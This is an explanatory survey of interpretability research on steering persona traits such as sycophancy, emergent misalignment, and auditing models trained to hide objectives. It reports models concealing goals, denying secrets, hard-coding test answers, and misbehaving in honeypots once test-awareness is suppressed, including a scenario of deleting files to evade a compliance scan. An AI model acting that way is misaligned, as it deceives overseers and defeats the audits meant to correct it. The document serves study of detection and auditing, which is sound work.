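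In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%. Such training can also make a model more likely to make up answers, so they tried both kinds of steering against hallucination. Both brought the hallucination score back to its original level, about 20 out of 100, but inference-time steering cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while preventative steering cut it to 79%. Inference-time steering also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering left that score intact.

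Chen and Arditi suggest that new facts and invented ones are hard to separate because the model's earlier training supports neither. If so, a push against unsupported statements will tend to suppress both. Even with the gentler method, the model scored 14 percentage points lower on what it was being trained to learn.

Testing general knowledge is a poor way to check for side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data designed to instil sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives the results at the strongest setting.

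| Model | Trait | Trait expression with steering | Harmful requests answered, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

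MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering got stronger, and the text stayed coherent, so the usual checks did not reveal the side effects. The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, its intended target. This side effect was welcome, because fine-tuning on made-up answers had apparently damaged the models' refusals, and the steering may mostly have prevented that damage.

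For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the HarmBench score did not change, but compliance with another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The weak effect on hallucination also differs from Chen and Arditi's results. They steered every layer and used data to teach the model true facts rather than the trait itself, whereas Tang and colleagues steered only one layer. Either difference could explain the gap.

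### The personas behind emergent misalignment

Sometimes the unwanted trait isn't visible in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

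The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on their test questions, steered with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others concerned sarcasm and satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

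Wang and colleagues think the model learns many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. It can get better at giving bad advice by adopting a nasty character, but it then takes on that character's other habits too. Some reasoning models they trained with rewards for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

Raising the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This experiment provides evidence in both directions, whereas the 2024 demonstrations only raised the features for flattery and secrecy. It is less convincing on side effects, because the researchers allowed up to 10% of the steered replies to be incoherent, which would be far too many in a product.

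Different features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Raising the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while raising a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

The toxic persona feature worked well as an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activity rose substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

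This was a fairly easy case, as the researchers acknowledge. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, it was easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to stand out. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the test questions, the features for the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones still ranked in the top 100. Someone looking for an unknown fault would then have to work out which of the 100 mattered.

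### Is sycophancy one trait?

Anyone who uses a single sycophancy vector assumes that sycophancy is a single behavior. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tests this by building separate difference-of-averages directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same in the early layers, with an overlap of about 0.99, but the overlap fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

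The researchers then steered with each direction in turn. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
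| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

This is good evidence that praise is controlled separately. The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker than it looks. The researchers had kept only questions the model could answer, so before steering it already agreed with every correct claim and almost no wrong ones. A direction that simply made the model more agreeable would raise agreement with wrong claims but couldn't raise agreement with correct ones. Pushing the other way would lower agreement with correct claims and leave agreement with wrong ones near zero. A single agreement mechanism could therefore produce much the same numbers.

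A harder test, which used questions about popular misconceptions, avoids most of this problem. The unsteered model agreed with 49.8% of the users' false claims, so steering could raise or lower the rate. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, and steering genuine agreement changed it 2.9 times as much. The separation seems real but partial, because steering one behaviour still changed the others.

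Sycophantic agreement may divide further, and the division may differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. The directions for the two had an overlap of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering the Llama model with a single combined vector reduced sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions at best. Using the two vectors separately, each with its own strength, reduced it to 9% and 7%. Steering Gemma with the vectors only moved its rate between 63% and 82%.

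Steering may also remove the most obvious sycophancy and leave the rest. *Beacon* (2025) reports that steering mostly suppressed emotional validation, and that a larger share of the remaining errors were hedged agreement that avoided conflict. The sample was tiny, with 11 errors left after steering.

The reduction may not depend on a sycophancy direction. Kelkar and colleagues tested ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, none of which were built to target sycophancy. On average, these achieved 68% of the CAA vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, although they were almost at right angles to it. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy, and the role vectors beat the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. The CAA vector's advantage over random vectors was similarly small, so some of the apparent control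 in Qwen may just be the effect of disturbing the model.

In Gemma, where random vectors did very little, the Skeptic vector lowered the sycophancy rate from about 60% to about 50%. On two-choice questions of opinion, a model would score about 50% whether it ignored the user's view or chose at random. Kelkar and colleagues therefore tested Qwen on 16 true and false factual claims, and it still got all of them right with the Skeptic or Judge vector. This shows that the vectors don't make Qwen contradict every claim, but the test is too small to show much else.

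### Twenty or thirty side effects at a time

How common side effects look depends on how many behaviours researchers measure. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* measured two besides the one it steered, while *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 66. The researchers in the second study steered three open-weight models towards and away from each behaviour they could control, at strengths that left the text intact, and had another model score the replies on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others, with links in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested.

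Most of these changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make the model either more expansive, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. This is a larger version of the length problem in the three-number example. A developer could perhaps correct for this pattern, but when the researchers removed it, about half of the links remained largely unchanged.

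The overlap between two directions was a poor guide to their side effects, explaining at most 19% of the variation, or 23% with the best refinement. One reason is that the overlap is the same whichever trait is steered, but the side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Later layers transform the change made by steering, so the geometry at the steered layer doesn't fully determine the side effects.

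Ong and colleagues did better by learning, from unsteered text, how a change at one layer affects a later one. In 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, also had some success predicting which SAE features would steer with few side effects, but the most useful predictor varied by model.

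Some side effects of steering appear only when requests include jailbreaks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In Llama-8B, they used a difference-of-averages vector built to preserve refusals of harmful requests. In ordinary tests with plainly harmful requests, the vector lowered safety only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is safest. When the researchers added jailbreaks to those requests, the vector lowered safety from 0.55 to 0.27.

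Reasoning tests would probably have missed this too. *SteeringSafety* (2025) finds that steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2% in every case, while steering refusal had widespread effects on other safety-related behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that raising sycophancy features in GPT-OSS-20B made the model more aware of being tested, about as much as raising scheming features did. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, steering its sycophancy could distort the evaluation meant to check the effects of that steering.

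A switch should change one trait and little else, and persona vectors don't meet that standard. Using one tends to change the target trait a lot and a few dozen others a little, and it occasionally has a large effect on something nobody had thought to measure.

### SAE features against simpler directions

Features from an SAE might steer more cleanly, since training encourages the SAE to describe each activation with only a few of them. *AxBench* (2025) was a setback for that hope. It tests how well a method can make a model bring a given concept into its replies. A judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

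rating = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The rating is the harmonic mean of three scores, so a reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the rating zero. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse than simple baselines, including a difference of averages, and a plain prompt did best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features had the wrong labels. They relabelled SAE features in Gemma-2-9B by matching their activity to tags, such as "baseball", that users put on forum posts. Steering with the best-matched features worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, but still not as well as prompting.

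The comparison somewhat favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for each feature, while *AxBench* used one strength for all. Their concepts were also simpler, which improved the results of prompting too. But features mostly closed the gap with prompts in bringing in the concept, so better labels probably explain a good part of the gain. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that choosing features by their effect on the output makes steering much better.

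A topic such as baseball is also easier to target than a trait. For traits, the best support for SAEs is still the emergent misalignment study, in which Wang and colleagues used them to find features that nobody had specified in advance. They say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. SAEs are less useful when researchers already know what they want to steer.

In that situation, even a plain difference of average activations may be the wrong choice. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared six ways of building a direction for a known concept, with SAE features as a reference, on 15 tasks and ten models. Average activations were best for detecting the concept, while average gradients, which attribution also relies on, were best for changing the output. The tasks concern matters such as gender, grammar and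 religion rather than sycophancy, but the result adds to the evidence from SAE features that monitoring a trait and turning it down may require two different directions.

### Steering, prompting and ordinary training

Prompting is the obvious alternative to steering, since it requires no access to the activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compares steering methods on the persona-vector traits while holding the text's coherence at the level that prompting achieves. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a fixed difference between average activations gave a trait score of 30.2, while one of the paper's own methods, designed to mimic the effect of a prompt, reached 76.5. Ordinary persona steering can evidently be improved a lot, and imitating prompts is one way to do it.

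*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, usually by more where the initial rate was higher. But in the experiments by Genadi and colleagues, telling Llama-3.2-3B to stay truthful worked almost as well as steering its attention heads.

The largest reduction came from ordinary training. Meta's newer 70-billion-parameter Llama model was far less sycophantic on Pandey's test than its predecessor. The two models presumably differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

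Training can also work quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

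A developer who can retrain a model therefore has little reason to rely on steering as the main remedy for sycophancy. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" that is more useful in research than in a product. Researchers can use it to test whether a direction has the effect its label describes. The toxic persona feature did, but many features labelled for deception did not.

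## Looking for secrets planted in test models

To steer a trait or train a probe for it, researchers have to know which trait they are looking for, and someone auditing a new model often doesn't. If the audit finds nothing, there is usually no way to tell whether the model has nothing hidden or the method missed it. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or secret. One group plants the secret, and another looks for it without knowing what it is. The first group can then check whether the second found it.

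### A model that wrote to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed this kind of auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Reward models score a language model's replies during training so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The test model's hidden aim was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when the high scores resulted from flaws in the reward models.

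*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired this aim. The model first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a harmless preference for chocolate in recipes and a harmful aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this. If it also acted on the other five, that would suggest a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

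To win the game, an auditor has to find the single motive behind all the odd behaviour. The chocolate is only a symptom of that motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that tried succeeded. The teams' techniques included inspecting active SAE features, which *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits with revealing the objective. But four teams are too few to compare tools properly, and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

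AI agents can play the game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time, and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both important for winning.

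The SAEs' usefulness depended on the text used to train them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the organism's own data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented Oxford documents. They worry that the SAE was acting as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. An auditor looking for a flaw that nobody planted may have no such documents to find.

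### Reading a secret or getting the model to say it

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared methods that read a model's internals with methods that use only its text. They trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. "Taboo" models give hints about a word such as "gold" but never say it. Another model follows instructions written in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters, and doesn't reveal their content. The last kind has learnt whether its user is a man or a woman and adjusts its advice accordingly, but denies knowing. Only this last kind makes a false statement, since a Taboo model is just following the rules of a game.

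A smaller model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from a reply and the output of one tool. One of the tools was the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of Taboo models, had found that the secret word "smile" became likely at around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. Other tools supplied SAE features or added random noise to the activations.

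The best methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message, on the theory that it has learnt secrecy only in its role as the assistant. When the prompts asked directly for the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs helped less, and no method worked well on the Taboo models.

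Cywiński and colleagues think the internal methods did poorly because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the secret may be missing from the activations during the refusal. When the prompts were ordinary requests and the secret affected the reply, the logit lens and SAEs clearly helped the auditor. The same tools gave little or no help on the original models, so they were detecting something that the secret-keeping training had added. Reading activations apparently works better when the auditor gives the model a task that requires the secret than when the auditor asks about it.

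### Putting questions to the activations

The logit lens gives an auditor single words, and an SAE gives a list of features that somebody has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains some placeholder tokens and a question. In an early layer, the researchers add one of the recorded activations at each placeholder:

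h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the recorded activation. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the added vector as long as h, whichever layer v came from.

The oracles learnt from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a personality the model had been instructed to adopt, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. None of the examples came from a secret-keeping model, yet the oracle for Gemma 2 9B named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For the hidden instruction, a Llama oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Oracles also matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

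An oracle might do well just by working out what text the model had read. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracles activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open-weight models correctly answered about 14% of questions on details such as the person's favourite food or sport, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The extra correct answers must have come from what the models had learnt about these people, but most answers were wrong.

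Wrong answers are hard to spot because the oracles never learnt to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When they asked one why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

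### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

Three kinds of secret are a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger one from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, agreeing with users who are wrong, and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it and with invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two methods, the stricter of which explicitly penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

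The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most useful additions were again methods that worked through text. A helper model wrote many varied prompts for prefilling, writing the user's side or continuing raw text, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

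Tools that used the models' internals helped only with the easier targets. On models that had learnt from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, their success rate was three to four points lower than chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty was the worst option, with a success rate of 22.3%. It evidently made the models more willing to confess, but they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time following these up.

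Some of the failures were due to the auditor rather than the tools. One model organism wrote code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE found features for competitive programming problems, which were an excellent clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might get more out of the same tools. In another case, SAEs raised detection of a hidden scepticism about AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but activation oracles detected it in 14 runs and two of the text-only methods each detected it in 15.

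### Turning an activation into words and back

An oracle answers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask, and the question itself may suggest an answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe an activation without a question. They use three copies of the same language model:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record one activation, h.
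2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, z.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ. It has no layers beyond the one that h came from.
4. Training changes the verbaliser and the reconstructor to make the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible on average.

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, through small changes to its weights that bring ĥ closer to h. This doesn't work for the verbaliser, because it produces words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts as numbers can. It learns by reinforcement instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to smaller errors.

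The rebuilding error doesn't measure whether the description is readable, and in some early runs the verbaliser drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at a given point in the text. They also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from this starting point.

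They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The starting summaries typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they lose 20% to 40% of the variance when converting activations to words and back.

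The verbaliser could in principle encode information in its choice of words, separate from their ordinary meaning. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. They also edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with "mouse", then steered the model by the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is some evidence that the descriptions identify information the model uses.

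The method requires a lot of compute because the verbaliser generates around 500 tokens for each activation, whereas a linear probe computes a single dot product. Applying it to every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

### Back to the hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the autoencoders on the organism that tries to please reward models. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original study. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the results for when the auditor had no access to the training data. The auditor found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

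In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the test model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this described in the autoencoder's output as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder's training text didn't include the invented Oxford documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the test model, which had been trained on them. A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general text had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive they shared.

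The choice of layer may have made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers trained this autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Results from autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through often included particular biases but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown secret wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training an autoencoder for each would multiply the computation needed.

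The autoencoder was also no help when the auditor could search the text from the first stage of training. The auditor typically searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Autoencoders are therefore most useful when the training data is unavailable or contains no obvious cause. Anthropic had already used autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 by the time it published these results.

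### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The descriptions contain a lot of invented detail. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the original text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text had just given someone's real name, but variously gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

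Lek and colleagues checked the claims in descriptions generated by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. For each autoencoder, more than 75% of the claims either contradicted the original text or had no support in it. The descriptions are evidently still informative, because a separate language model, given only the description, could pick the real continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

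Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They checked only claims about the text, which can be compared with the original, and such a comparison cannot test a claim that the model suspects a trap.

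A false description can still lead to a good reconstruction if it is false in a consistent way. If a librarian always labels sailing books "mountaineering", a colleague who has learnt this habit can still use the label to find them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding an activation shows only that the text contains enough information to identify it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested individual claims and found cases in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a claim whose content was false.

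A true and informative statement, conversely, may earn the verbaliser nothing. If all activations have length one, the smallest average error possible after reading z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. Lek and colleagues give the example of four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the best possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

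Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it is "right" and so earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth in unsupported claims. It still doesn't check the description against the text, so it can reward false statements.

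### Starting from nonsense

The autoencoders begin with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, so they might go on repeating those guesses. A robustness test on Qwen2.5-7B checked for this by changing the guesses. The testers first ended every starting summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to identify any of them.

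They then asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely false, and trained an autoencoder on them. Another model judged how many of the trained autoencoder's claims were true of the text.

| Starting summaries | Plausible claims, before → after reinforcement learning | Variance explained, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% → 7.6% | 0.61 → 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% → 0.7% | 0.33 → 0.68 |

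The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore almost no evidence that the descriptions are true.

Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder given only the part of each summary about the end of the text reached 0.67, so a few accurate words may account for most of the score.

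Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the testers used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more accurate claims despite a lower reconstruction score (0.61). Larger models may produce better descriptions, but their reconstruction scores wouldn't show it.

Researchers also haven't settled whether training makes the invention worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In the robustness test, ordinary descriptions became less accurate as training went on. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open-weight models and found that an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the reconstruction score in all three, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96.

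### How far a planted secret resembles a natural one

All these methods have mainly been tested on secrets planted in a finished model by a short burst of training on one subject. Such training can leave unusually clear traces. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that amplifying the average difference in activations between such a model and the original often exposed what the model had learnt. The same problem made internal methods do unrealistically well on the Taboo models in Cywiński and colleagues' first draft, so they had to retrain the models with ten unrelated chats for every example that taught the secret.

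Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more systematically. They used seven methods to train 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes and a fixation on submarines. They matched how often models with the same quirk displayed it, so that none would be easier to read just because its behaviour was more obvious.

Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained on specially written texts. They identified it only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into the data of an ordinary training stage, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, and 16.3% of the time when the model had picked it up by imitating another test model's replies. The difference may be due to the odd style of the specially written texts, which leaves a trace in the model that ordinary-looking replies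 don't.

Diluting the training data, as Cywiński and colleagues did, made the test harder only in some cases. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the exact percentages may not carry over to deception in a large model. But how a secret is planted clearly affects how easy it is to find, and *AuditBench* shows the same in a much larger model. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

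A test model may also fail to show the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. When an auditor misses a behaviour, the reason may be that the model rarely shows it rather than a fault in the auditing tool.

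Planted secrets may in one respect be harder to find than natural ones, because most of these test models were explicitly trained to deny them. A model that flatters people because human raters liked flattery has had no practice at hiding it, so an auditor can find the flattery by talking to the model. *AuditBench*'s own flattering models revealed the habit in ordinary chat. But if a model worked out for itself that it should hide something, nobody knows whether its secret would resemble a planted one.

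A tool that fails to uncover a planted secret probably shouldn't be trusted much in a real audit, but success is weaker evidence because the secret may have been unusually easy to read. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, the strongest results generally came from comparing a test model with the model it was made from. A developer can similarly compare two stages of its own training, but a flaw that developed gradually may already be present in both.

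## What audits of released models have found

Anthropic compared stages of training in this way in 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had planted a flaw in the model, so the auditors had no known answer to check their findings against. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved about 11% of the time in one set of tests. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but most of its replies mentioned that the situation looked like a test, so the auditors worried that its good behaviour might not carry over to real work. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception came partly from recognising the tests.

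### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes an experiment with 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant has been passing a company's private techniques to students. It learns from company emails that a compliance scan could expose this, and that it could delete the files during system maintenance without leaving a record.

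The auditors collected 14 directions that might represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Four were SAE features that had become more active on such tests as training went on, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The auditors found six more by other means, such as looking at which features were active when the model wrote that it was being tested. One of these was labeled "Living in a simulation or dream". The last four came from pairs of short prompts. For one, the auditors took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

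They then steered the model away from each direction, at every token, and repeated the tests.

| Test | Replies that mention a test, without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Suppressing most of them raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero, so the 8–9% figure is the largest of many results and not typical.

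As a control, the auditors pushed the model along ten randomly chosen SAE features by the same amount. Mentions of testing fell less, and the model never misbehaved in up to 1,000 replies. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour didn't come merely from disturbing the model. The control is less exact for the directions made from pairs of prompts, because the auditors matched the length of the random features only to that of the other SAE features.

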